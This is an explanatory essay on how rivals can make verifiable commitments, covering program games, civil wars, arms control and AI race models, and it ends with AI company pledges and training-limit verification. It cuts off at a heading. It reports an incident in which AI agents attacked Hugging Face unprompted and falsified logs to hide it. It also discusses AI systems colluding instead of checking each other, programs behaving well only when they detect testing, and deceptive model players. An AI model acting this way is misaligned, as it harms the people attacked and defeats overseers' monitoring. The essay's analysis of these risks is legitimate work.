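Cooper and colleagues describe this as a decentralised version of joint simulation, an idea from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer in which all players watch the same simulation before acting. With a shared list, the programs can support essentially every outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can, without identical code. A simulated program receives only the rest of the list, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated.

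If each program uses its own random numbers, simulation-based programs can no longer support every outcome that matching programs can. Suppose Alice uses private random numbers to cheat occasionally, and punishing her takes two other players acting together. Each of them simulates Alice with different random numbers, so one may see her cheat while the other sees her behave. Then only one punishes her, which isn't enough. A shared list of random numbers avoids this, but the players have to agree in advance where the list comes from, and they have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers instead.

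### Cooperation between similar programs

Rivals may also be able to predict each other's choices without seeing any code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* describes an AI system that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy or near-copy of itself. The system might reason that it should cooperate because both will probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, the system should cooperate because its cooperation is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, it should defect because its choice doesn't affect the copy's. Program games avoid this dispute because the decision to be analyzed is which program each system's designer should submit.

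In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a signal of how similar the two are. Suppose both cooperate if the signal is "alike" and defect otherwise, and that two copies get "alike" 90 per cent of the time. Each then averages 1.9. If a program that always defects would get "alike" 30 per cent of the time against a copy, it would average 1.6, so neither program gains by switching to it. In general, with these payoffs, the signal must be more than twice as likely to be "alike" for a true copy as for a defector. Oesterheld suggests that revealing so little may be an advantage, because full source code allows a great many equilibria, including very bad ones, while a similarity signal may add only good ones.

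The danger is that a program that will defect can look like one that will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, showing the programs makes no difference. The stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are still those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

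In computer experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased cooperation. They regard this partly as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or argue against one another, and systems that are transparent to one another may collude instead.

### Rivals that are hard to run

Simulation lets A predict B's decision without understanding B, but A still needs B's program, enough computing power to run it and the information B will have when it decides. If one simulation takes a day, Oesterheld's program needs nine days on average at ε = 0.1 and more than three months at ε = 0.01. A clever compiler could shorten this by recognising that the two programs will just keep simulating each other until one cooperates, but that requires some understanding of B's code, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

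Simulation is unlikely to work for systems that A can't simply run. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers still can't fully predict the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, despite years of effort and a map of all its connections. She doubts that greater intelligence alone would let one AI system see through another that is nearly as complex. Rivals could jointly build a much larger system to judge whether each of them is sincere, but running it might take more resources than the deals it made possible were worth.

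Private inputs cause a different kind of error. If B's program will act on a secret intelligence report, A can simulate the program perfectly and still predict the wrong move, because A has to guess the report's contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's program to handle private information, but their version relies on the players disclosing it, under safeguards against misuse.

Unequal computing power may be less of an obstacle to this kind of trust than it seems. Suppose A can simulate B, but B has far too little computing power to simulate A. A can publish a very short program that runs B's program and copies its move. B can read the short program without simulating the rest of A's reasoning, and B's best reply is to cooperate. B still needs proof that the short program will determine what A does.

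A simulated party may also notice that it is in a simulation. Suppose B plans to defect in reality but to cooperate whenever it recognises a simulation. If Oesterheld's program uses a very small ε, B gains from this plan once it recognises more than half of its simulations. A can prevent this by giving the simulated B exactly the same inputs as the real one. B then has to cooperate every time, because A might be watching any of its decisions. Matching the inputs is possible for a short program in a closed game, but much harder for an AI system that draws on the news, the time of day and the tone of a message. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that a tester learns nothing about how a program behaves on inputs that the program can tell apart from the test.

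### Language models in program games

When people have written the programs, reading the rival's code has often been of little use. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament whose top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Many entrants in such tournaments have searched their opponents' code for telltale words. As far as Oesterheld could remember, one winner contained the words these entrants were looking for but defected anyway.

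Some language models can usually predict how a strategy will behave by reading its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The models were significantly worse at predicting strategies that involve chance.

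An accuracy of 88 per cent is above the three-quarters threshold that applies when ε is very small. But at ε = 0.1, two copies of Oesterheld's program with that accuracy would cooperate only about 66 per cent of the time. The comparison probably overstates the models' ability, because the strategies they read were short and did not try to predict the models in return. However, all 12 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

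Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a grid game where players collect coins and can take each other's. Each match lasted ten stages. At each stage, both players read their opponent's program from the previous stage and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

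The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative players relied heavily on countermeasures and often imitated their opponents' code directly. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single model, and the players met repeatedly, which by itself makes cooperation easier.

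Cooperation is harder when rivals meet only once, which is closer to a race that one side can win for good. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models that reason better defected more readily in single games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they are to their opponents can lead them to cooperate. Transparency alone may not be enough. In an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, AI agents that learned by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they could see each other's policies.

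## What do wars, arms control and laboratory experiments show?

Human rivals can at best let in inspectors or find an outsider to enforce a deal. They have no source code to publish, and nobody can run a copy of a government to see what it will do. If the theory is right, their deals should fail when neither inspection nor outside enforcement is available or safe, even if both sides want peace.

### Disarming after a civil war

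Only 20 per cent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Barbara Walter, 1997) argues that disarmament explains the difference. States can keep their armies after making peace, but a government and rebels within one country eventually have to disband or merge their forces. A side that complies with such a deal loses the means to punish cheating or survive an attack.

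A study of 41 civil wars found that the two sides held formal talks in 17 of them. In 16 of those, they drafted at least a ceasefire, so they could often agree on terms. But only eight settlements succeeded.

| | Wars with talks | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside guarantee** | 6 | 6 |
| **No outside guarantee** | 11 | 2 |

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both countries the warring parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. They bought the loyalty of Yemen's tribes and of Colombia's generals, whose army had largely stayed out of the fighting.

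Other explanations fared worse. Settlements ended two of the ten wars in countries that would have been easy to divide and four of the 23 in countries that were impossible to divide. These similar rates fit Fearon's doubts that indivisible prizes explain why deals fail. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others. Among the 17 wars with talks, a military stalemate was the only other factor that helped predict success.

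In the talks that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, each side feared letting the other control the army. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and leave Ian Smith, the white prime minister, every seat in Parliament than have a majority while Smith controlled the army. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops in the country until a new government took over.

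Outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, and then the guarantees would explain little. To check for this, Walter looked at settlements that lacked outside protection. In Uganda in 1985, the parties had already agreed how to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and nobody carried out the agreement. In Chad, a unity government took office in 1979, but the promised African force did not arrive on time and the war soon resumed.

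Still, a score of six out of six overstates the evidence. Walter counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, so her two cases of this kind, both in Lebanon, were successes partly by definition. She counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, although three African states had promised troops. Counting that promise would add a guarantee that failed. Some of the successes did not last. Walter records a successful settlement in Lebanon in 1976, but historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 settlement collapsed in 1983.

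Forceful protection may also matter less than Walter's theory implies, and *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether it is necessary at all. In Nicaragua, the outside guarantee consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have defeated the national army. The offer of self-governing zones, covering a fifth of the country, may have reassured the rebels more because they could police the zones themselves. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter gives power-sharing more weight and argues that rivals carry out a settlement when they have both protection while they disarm and a guaranteed place in the first government.

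### When inspection helps an attacker

Powerful states rarely have anyone above them who could guarantee a deal, so they have to rely on checking each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to such checks. A state could prove that it is not arming by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrated the same difficulty with a country that could not prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

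In Coe and Vaynman's model, A monitors B, and B can try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, in which case A finds out. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the largest reward A can offer B for compliance and withdraw if it catches B trying to arm. G is how much better off B would be if it were armed than if it were punished. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 65 and k is 1. The right side is 5.5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so B will comply only if A has at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attempt.

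τ also has an upper limit, because A would rather attack if it learned too much. Suppose A's spies can already detect 20 per cent of attempts and A values the deal at 5 more than attacking a closed B. If each further 10 percentage points of detection raises the value of an attack by 1, reaching 50 per cent raises it by only 3 and the deal survives. If each 10 points raises it by 2, reaching 50 per cent raises it by 6 and A would attack. B could then safely open up only as far as 45 per cent, where B would still cheat.

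So a deal that relies on inspection is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is no more than the most openness that is safe. In the model, if openness gave an attacker no help, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. Transparency can help here because the shift in power depends on a decision to arm, which inspectors can detect. In Powell's case, the rival grows stronger whatever anyone does, so transparency cannot help.

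### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to convince UN inspectors that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In 2003, the United States invaded, largely to stop programmes that Iraq was no longer running.

To show that it had no weapons, Iraq would have had to open every place that might hide them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this would have endangered Saddam Hussein's life and his regime. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate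 with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces or the security office. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They were reasoning like A in the unravelling argument, which fails when providing proof would harm an innocent party too. They did have grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure American intelligence agencies.

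A more familiar explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Investigators favoured versions of this view after the war. Coe and Vaynman reject it, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz (2018), but the pattern of obstruction does not rule it out, because a bluffing government would also have shielded the office that was supposed to be hiding the weapons. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American response to his refusal of inspectors.

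The two motives are compatible, and under either one, Iraq could not reassure the United States without making itself vulnerable to someone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off there would have been no war. That holds only if the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

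Inspection on land was feasible, since the Allies had already inspected Germany after 1918. France insisted on it, and Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France, so even a friendly inspector could have done damage by showing France how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise.

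The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count missile silos without entering the other's territory.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles that were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

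In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

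The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no verification regime. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then violated it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and biology is an extreme case. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make weapons, and even a small one can do great harm, so inspectors would need access to very many sites. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defence research and companies' secrets. In the model's terms, Washington thought the proposed inspections were too weak to deter cheating and already too revealing to be safe.

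Coe and Vaynman support their theory with records of what officials believed at the time, which is stronger evidence than a match between predictions and outcomes. But they chose three settings that involve some of history's most intense rivalries, so these cases cannot show how often the trade-off determines the outcome elsewhere.

Other analysts think the main obstacle comes before enforcement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone worries about enforcing it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, claims that Russia and China oppose the kind of stability the United States wants, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that rivals with opposed aims would still gain by reaching the same balance of power more cheaply. If they are right, hostility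 alone cannot explain why rivals keep paying for an arms race, although it does make cheating more tempting.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A treaty that limits warheads would require inspectors to tell real ones from dummies, but no state will let a rival study how its warheads work. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

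1. The host secretly loads two identical sets of detectors with counts that are the negative image of the reference warhead. If 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector through the warhead, the host preloads it with 700.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test.
3. Both warheads are placed in a neutron beam. If they match, every detector ends up at about 1,000, which tells the inspector nothing about the design.
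4. If the host has replaced dense material in the tested warhead with something lighter, more neutrons get through and some detectors read well above 1,000.

The random choice stops the host from adjusting one set to suit a fake, because the inspector might use that set on the real warhead.

Glaser and his co-authors tested the idea in computer simulations, and a 2016 experiment used real neutrons and detectors on arrangements of metal cubes. Published tests of this method have used stand-ins rather than actual warheads. The inspector also needs a reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps by picking it at random from a missile on active duty. The method can confirm only the warheads that the host presents. It cannot do the harder job of finding any that the host has hidden.

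### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can vary the length of the future and the size of a shift in power in games with small stakes, which historians cannot do with real wars. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play a version of Fearon's model of shifting power. In each round, A offered B a share of a prize worth 1. If B refused, each player paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the prize in that round and every later one. A had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance afterwards. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 70 per cent for half of the students and 30 per cent for the rest.

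In the longer game, B expects 2.13 from refusing at once. If B accepts, it can expect at most 1.56, even if A gives it the whole first prize, because A will keep most of the later ones. B should therefore refuse any first offer. In the shorter game, B expects only 0.8 from refusing, so it should accept any first offer of about 0.73 or more.

Students in each session played through the experiment twice. In the second run, students refused 63 per cent of first offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The first run showed no such difference. The gap in the second run was much larger among offers of at least 0.7, with students refusing 61 per cent in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one.

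The students therefore moved in the predicted direction, but the exact predictions failed. In the longer game, they accepted more than a third of the offers they should have refused. In the shorter game, they refused half the offers, although theory predicts no refusals. One reason is that offers in that game averaged only 0.63, less than B should have accepted.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested another way a long future can cause conflict. Its 72 participants, in pairs, could share a prize of 100 in every round, but each had to pay 30 a round for arms. If either chose to fight, both paid for arms one last time, and the fight destroyed 30 of that round's prize. The winner then took all later prizes without having to arm. The experimenters varied the chance of another round.

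| Chance of another round | Expected payoff from sharing | Expected payoff from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The effect is large, but the experiment tests incentives rather than mistrust. In the two longer games, fighting paid each player more on average than armed peace, so even players who trusted each other completely had reason to fight. Sharing the prize without arms would have been best for both, and worth 200 to each player in the longest game, but players did not have that option.

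The result also depends on how destructive fighting is. In the follow-up experiment *The Costs of Conflict*, the amount destroyed depends on how heavily the players have armed, and this makes cooperation more likely. In both of the original experiments, the players risked small sums, and none had to answer to an army or an electorate.

### Agreements that held

These experiments seem to contradict the usual finding, from prisoner's dilemma experiments that McBride and Skaperdas cite, that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. But in these games, the loser of a fight can never retaliate. A long future supports a deal if both rivals will still be able to hurt each other later, but undermines it if one of them can win permanently.

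Many agreements between states meet the first condition. Walter explains that states often accept some risk of cheating because they keep their armies, so a broken treaty leaves them little worse off. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the INF Treaty and other agreements, since abandoned, made the East-West rivalry more stable and predictable. Inside Colombia, the parties kept the peace they made in 1958 without an outside guarantor, by dividing offices equally and alternating the presidency.

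None of these agreements depended on complete proof of compliance. The parties limited things that were easy to see, or set limits under which a small violation would matter little. Coe and Vaynman note that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. Such arrangements are also fragile. Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

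### How much was lost

Researchers have measured rivals' spending on arms far better than the value of what the rivals were competing for. Coe and Vaynman put military spending in 2016 at 2.2 per cent of world output, or $2.7 trillion. They also calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Neither figure measures how much of a prize's value the competition consumed, because most of a country's output is never in dispute, some military spending would continue under any realistic treaty, and the figures leave out what wars destroy. The figures do show that states usually use most of their resources for other purposes, unlike the equal rivals in Hirshleifer and Skaperdas's models, who put half or more into arms.

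In laboratory games, the share lost can be calculated from the rules. A refusal in Tingley's game cost the two players 0.4 between them, which is 12 per cent of the expected total prize in the longer game and 28 per cent in the shorter one. In McBride and Skaperdas's longest game, a fight consumed about 23 per cent of the total, while armed peace consumed 60 per cent because both players had to keep paying for arms. The experimenters chose those costs, so the percentages don't measure how much real rivals waste. But they show that avoiding war may not prevent most of the loss if both sides have to keep arming.

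## Can AI developers and governments verify each other's restraint?

The naval treaties did not need inspectors because battleships were hard to hide. AI developers would have to limit things that are harder to see, such as how fast they train stronger systems and how many precautions they skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race between AI developers and found that it often becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about one another.

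### A race that uses up safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

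A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.3 higher than B's, both know this, and e = 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, B could win by cutting its own to just under 0.5, which would give it almost an even chance of a working AI instead of no chance. B can do something similar whenever A's safety level is above 0.3, so A cuts its level to 0.3. B could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain and leave B no better off than losing. A therefore wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

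The table applies the model's formulas to three races and shows the average risk of disaster in each.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Uniformly weak fields and close races both become rarer as μ grows, but close races do so more slowly, so public knowledge is more dangerous when μ is large. The last row shows an exception, where public knowledge can be safer because enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

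The harmful information in the model is who is ahead. No team in the model can prove its safety level or commit to one. If two teams could both commit to total safety, the more capable one would win without a disaster. The result therefore supports designing checks that reveal a developer's precautions but not its progress, rather than avoiding checks altogether.

Secrecy looks worse when a race lasts long enough for competitors to respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can hardly respond to a violation it cannot see.

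Other models change what happens to developers who lose the race or are careless. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but any disaster harms only them, so one developer's carelessness is less of a threat to the rest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. This makes losing less bad, much as lower enmity would, but only if the winner keeps the promise.

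*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in such a race and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The researchers asked whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. This fits the older model's warning about telling competitors who is ahead, though players in an experiment risk far less than companies do.

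The teams in Armstrong's model compete by cutting safety rather than by spending money. A 42 per cent risk of disaster means that the winner gets, on average, 42 per cent less than a working AI would have been worth to it.

Spending on AI, like spending on a patent race, also produces useful goods, which may be worth more than they cost. The loss from rivalry between AI companies therefore depends on how much they spend only to stay ahead of each other, and on the harm that follows from the precautions they skip, rather than on the total they invest. But slowing down also delays whatever good the systems would have done.

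### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

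If two evenly matched companies followed this rule, both would continue, even if each was willing to stop if the other did. Under a conditional commitment, each would instead pause if the other were bound to pause. The rule also removes the pause in close races, which are the most dangerous in Armstrong's model when everyone's capability is public. Breaking the policy would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation but have few other consequences, because the company can rewrite its own policy.

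In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a July letter of that name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

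Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

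Embedded evaluators can see much more than someone who only tests a finished model, because they can watch training as it happens and check whether a company follows its stated procedures. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If a company cheated by expelling its evaluators, it could hardly hide it. But evaluators can confirm restraint only if the company has promised some, and the September pledges set no limit on the speed of training. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed more rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security.

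Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also set out principles for a law and described several voluntary steps:

- Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.
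- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and plans to move more than 100 others.

Evaluators inside Anthropic could check all of these measures, but competitors would have to trust the evaluators' findings. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, so Anthropic has few promises to break. He does not think voluntary measures are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Under the law he proposes, regulators could block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company, so violations would carry a penalty that they now lack.

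Until then, the main penalty is lost goodwill. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good fit. He also objects that a company that races in order to set a good example makes the others race too.

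Others doubt that the companies should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

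### What governments have promised

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. The signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

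The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast a company may train models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors report to the company's own board, which does not reassure competitors.

The companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by then. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good.

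The United States and China have promised each other even less. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. A government that kept quiet about an accident would risk little unless the other side found out by itself. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release.

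After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise is hard to check, like the voter's promise in Schelling's example of a vote sold in a secret ballot. An outsider can see a missile launch but not whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

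Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. At the November summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

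### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without permission. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100 days on about 29,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts. These are round numbers for illustration. Inspectors could look for traces of such a run in several ways.

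| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Registered chips that have gone missing | Chips that nobody registered | Makers have sales records, but rivals would need a shared register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Unknown sites, and what the chips compute | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Attested workload records | False reports of what monitored chips did | Work on any other chip | Some parts exist, but not a system that rival states could rely on |
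| Power monitoring | Large sites and sudden changes in use | Small sites, and the purpose of the work | Meters are available now |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Projects whose few staff are loyal or afraid | Possible now where the law protects them |

Chip accounting needs few inspectors. If a company has secretly moved 5 per cent of its registered chips and an inspector asks to see 60 of them, picked at random by serial number, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is missing. Compiling a complete register is harder. American sales records do not cover chips made in China, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, since companies can rent computing power in other countries.

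Workload records address cheating that needs no secret site. A country with a million legal chips would need only 3 per cent of them for the forbidden run. To rule this out, each chip could keep a signed log of its work, backed by attestation. A developer would also save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data it used. An inspector could then pick a few intervals at random and repeat them to see whether the results match. Repeating one hundredth of a run takes about a hundredth of the computing, though small rounding differences between machines make an exact match difficult.

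The logs would have to be kept where neither the AI nor its owner could alter them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

No method in the table is reliable alone, so researchers propose combining them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

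### What an inspector could steal

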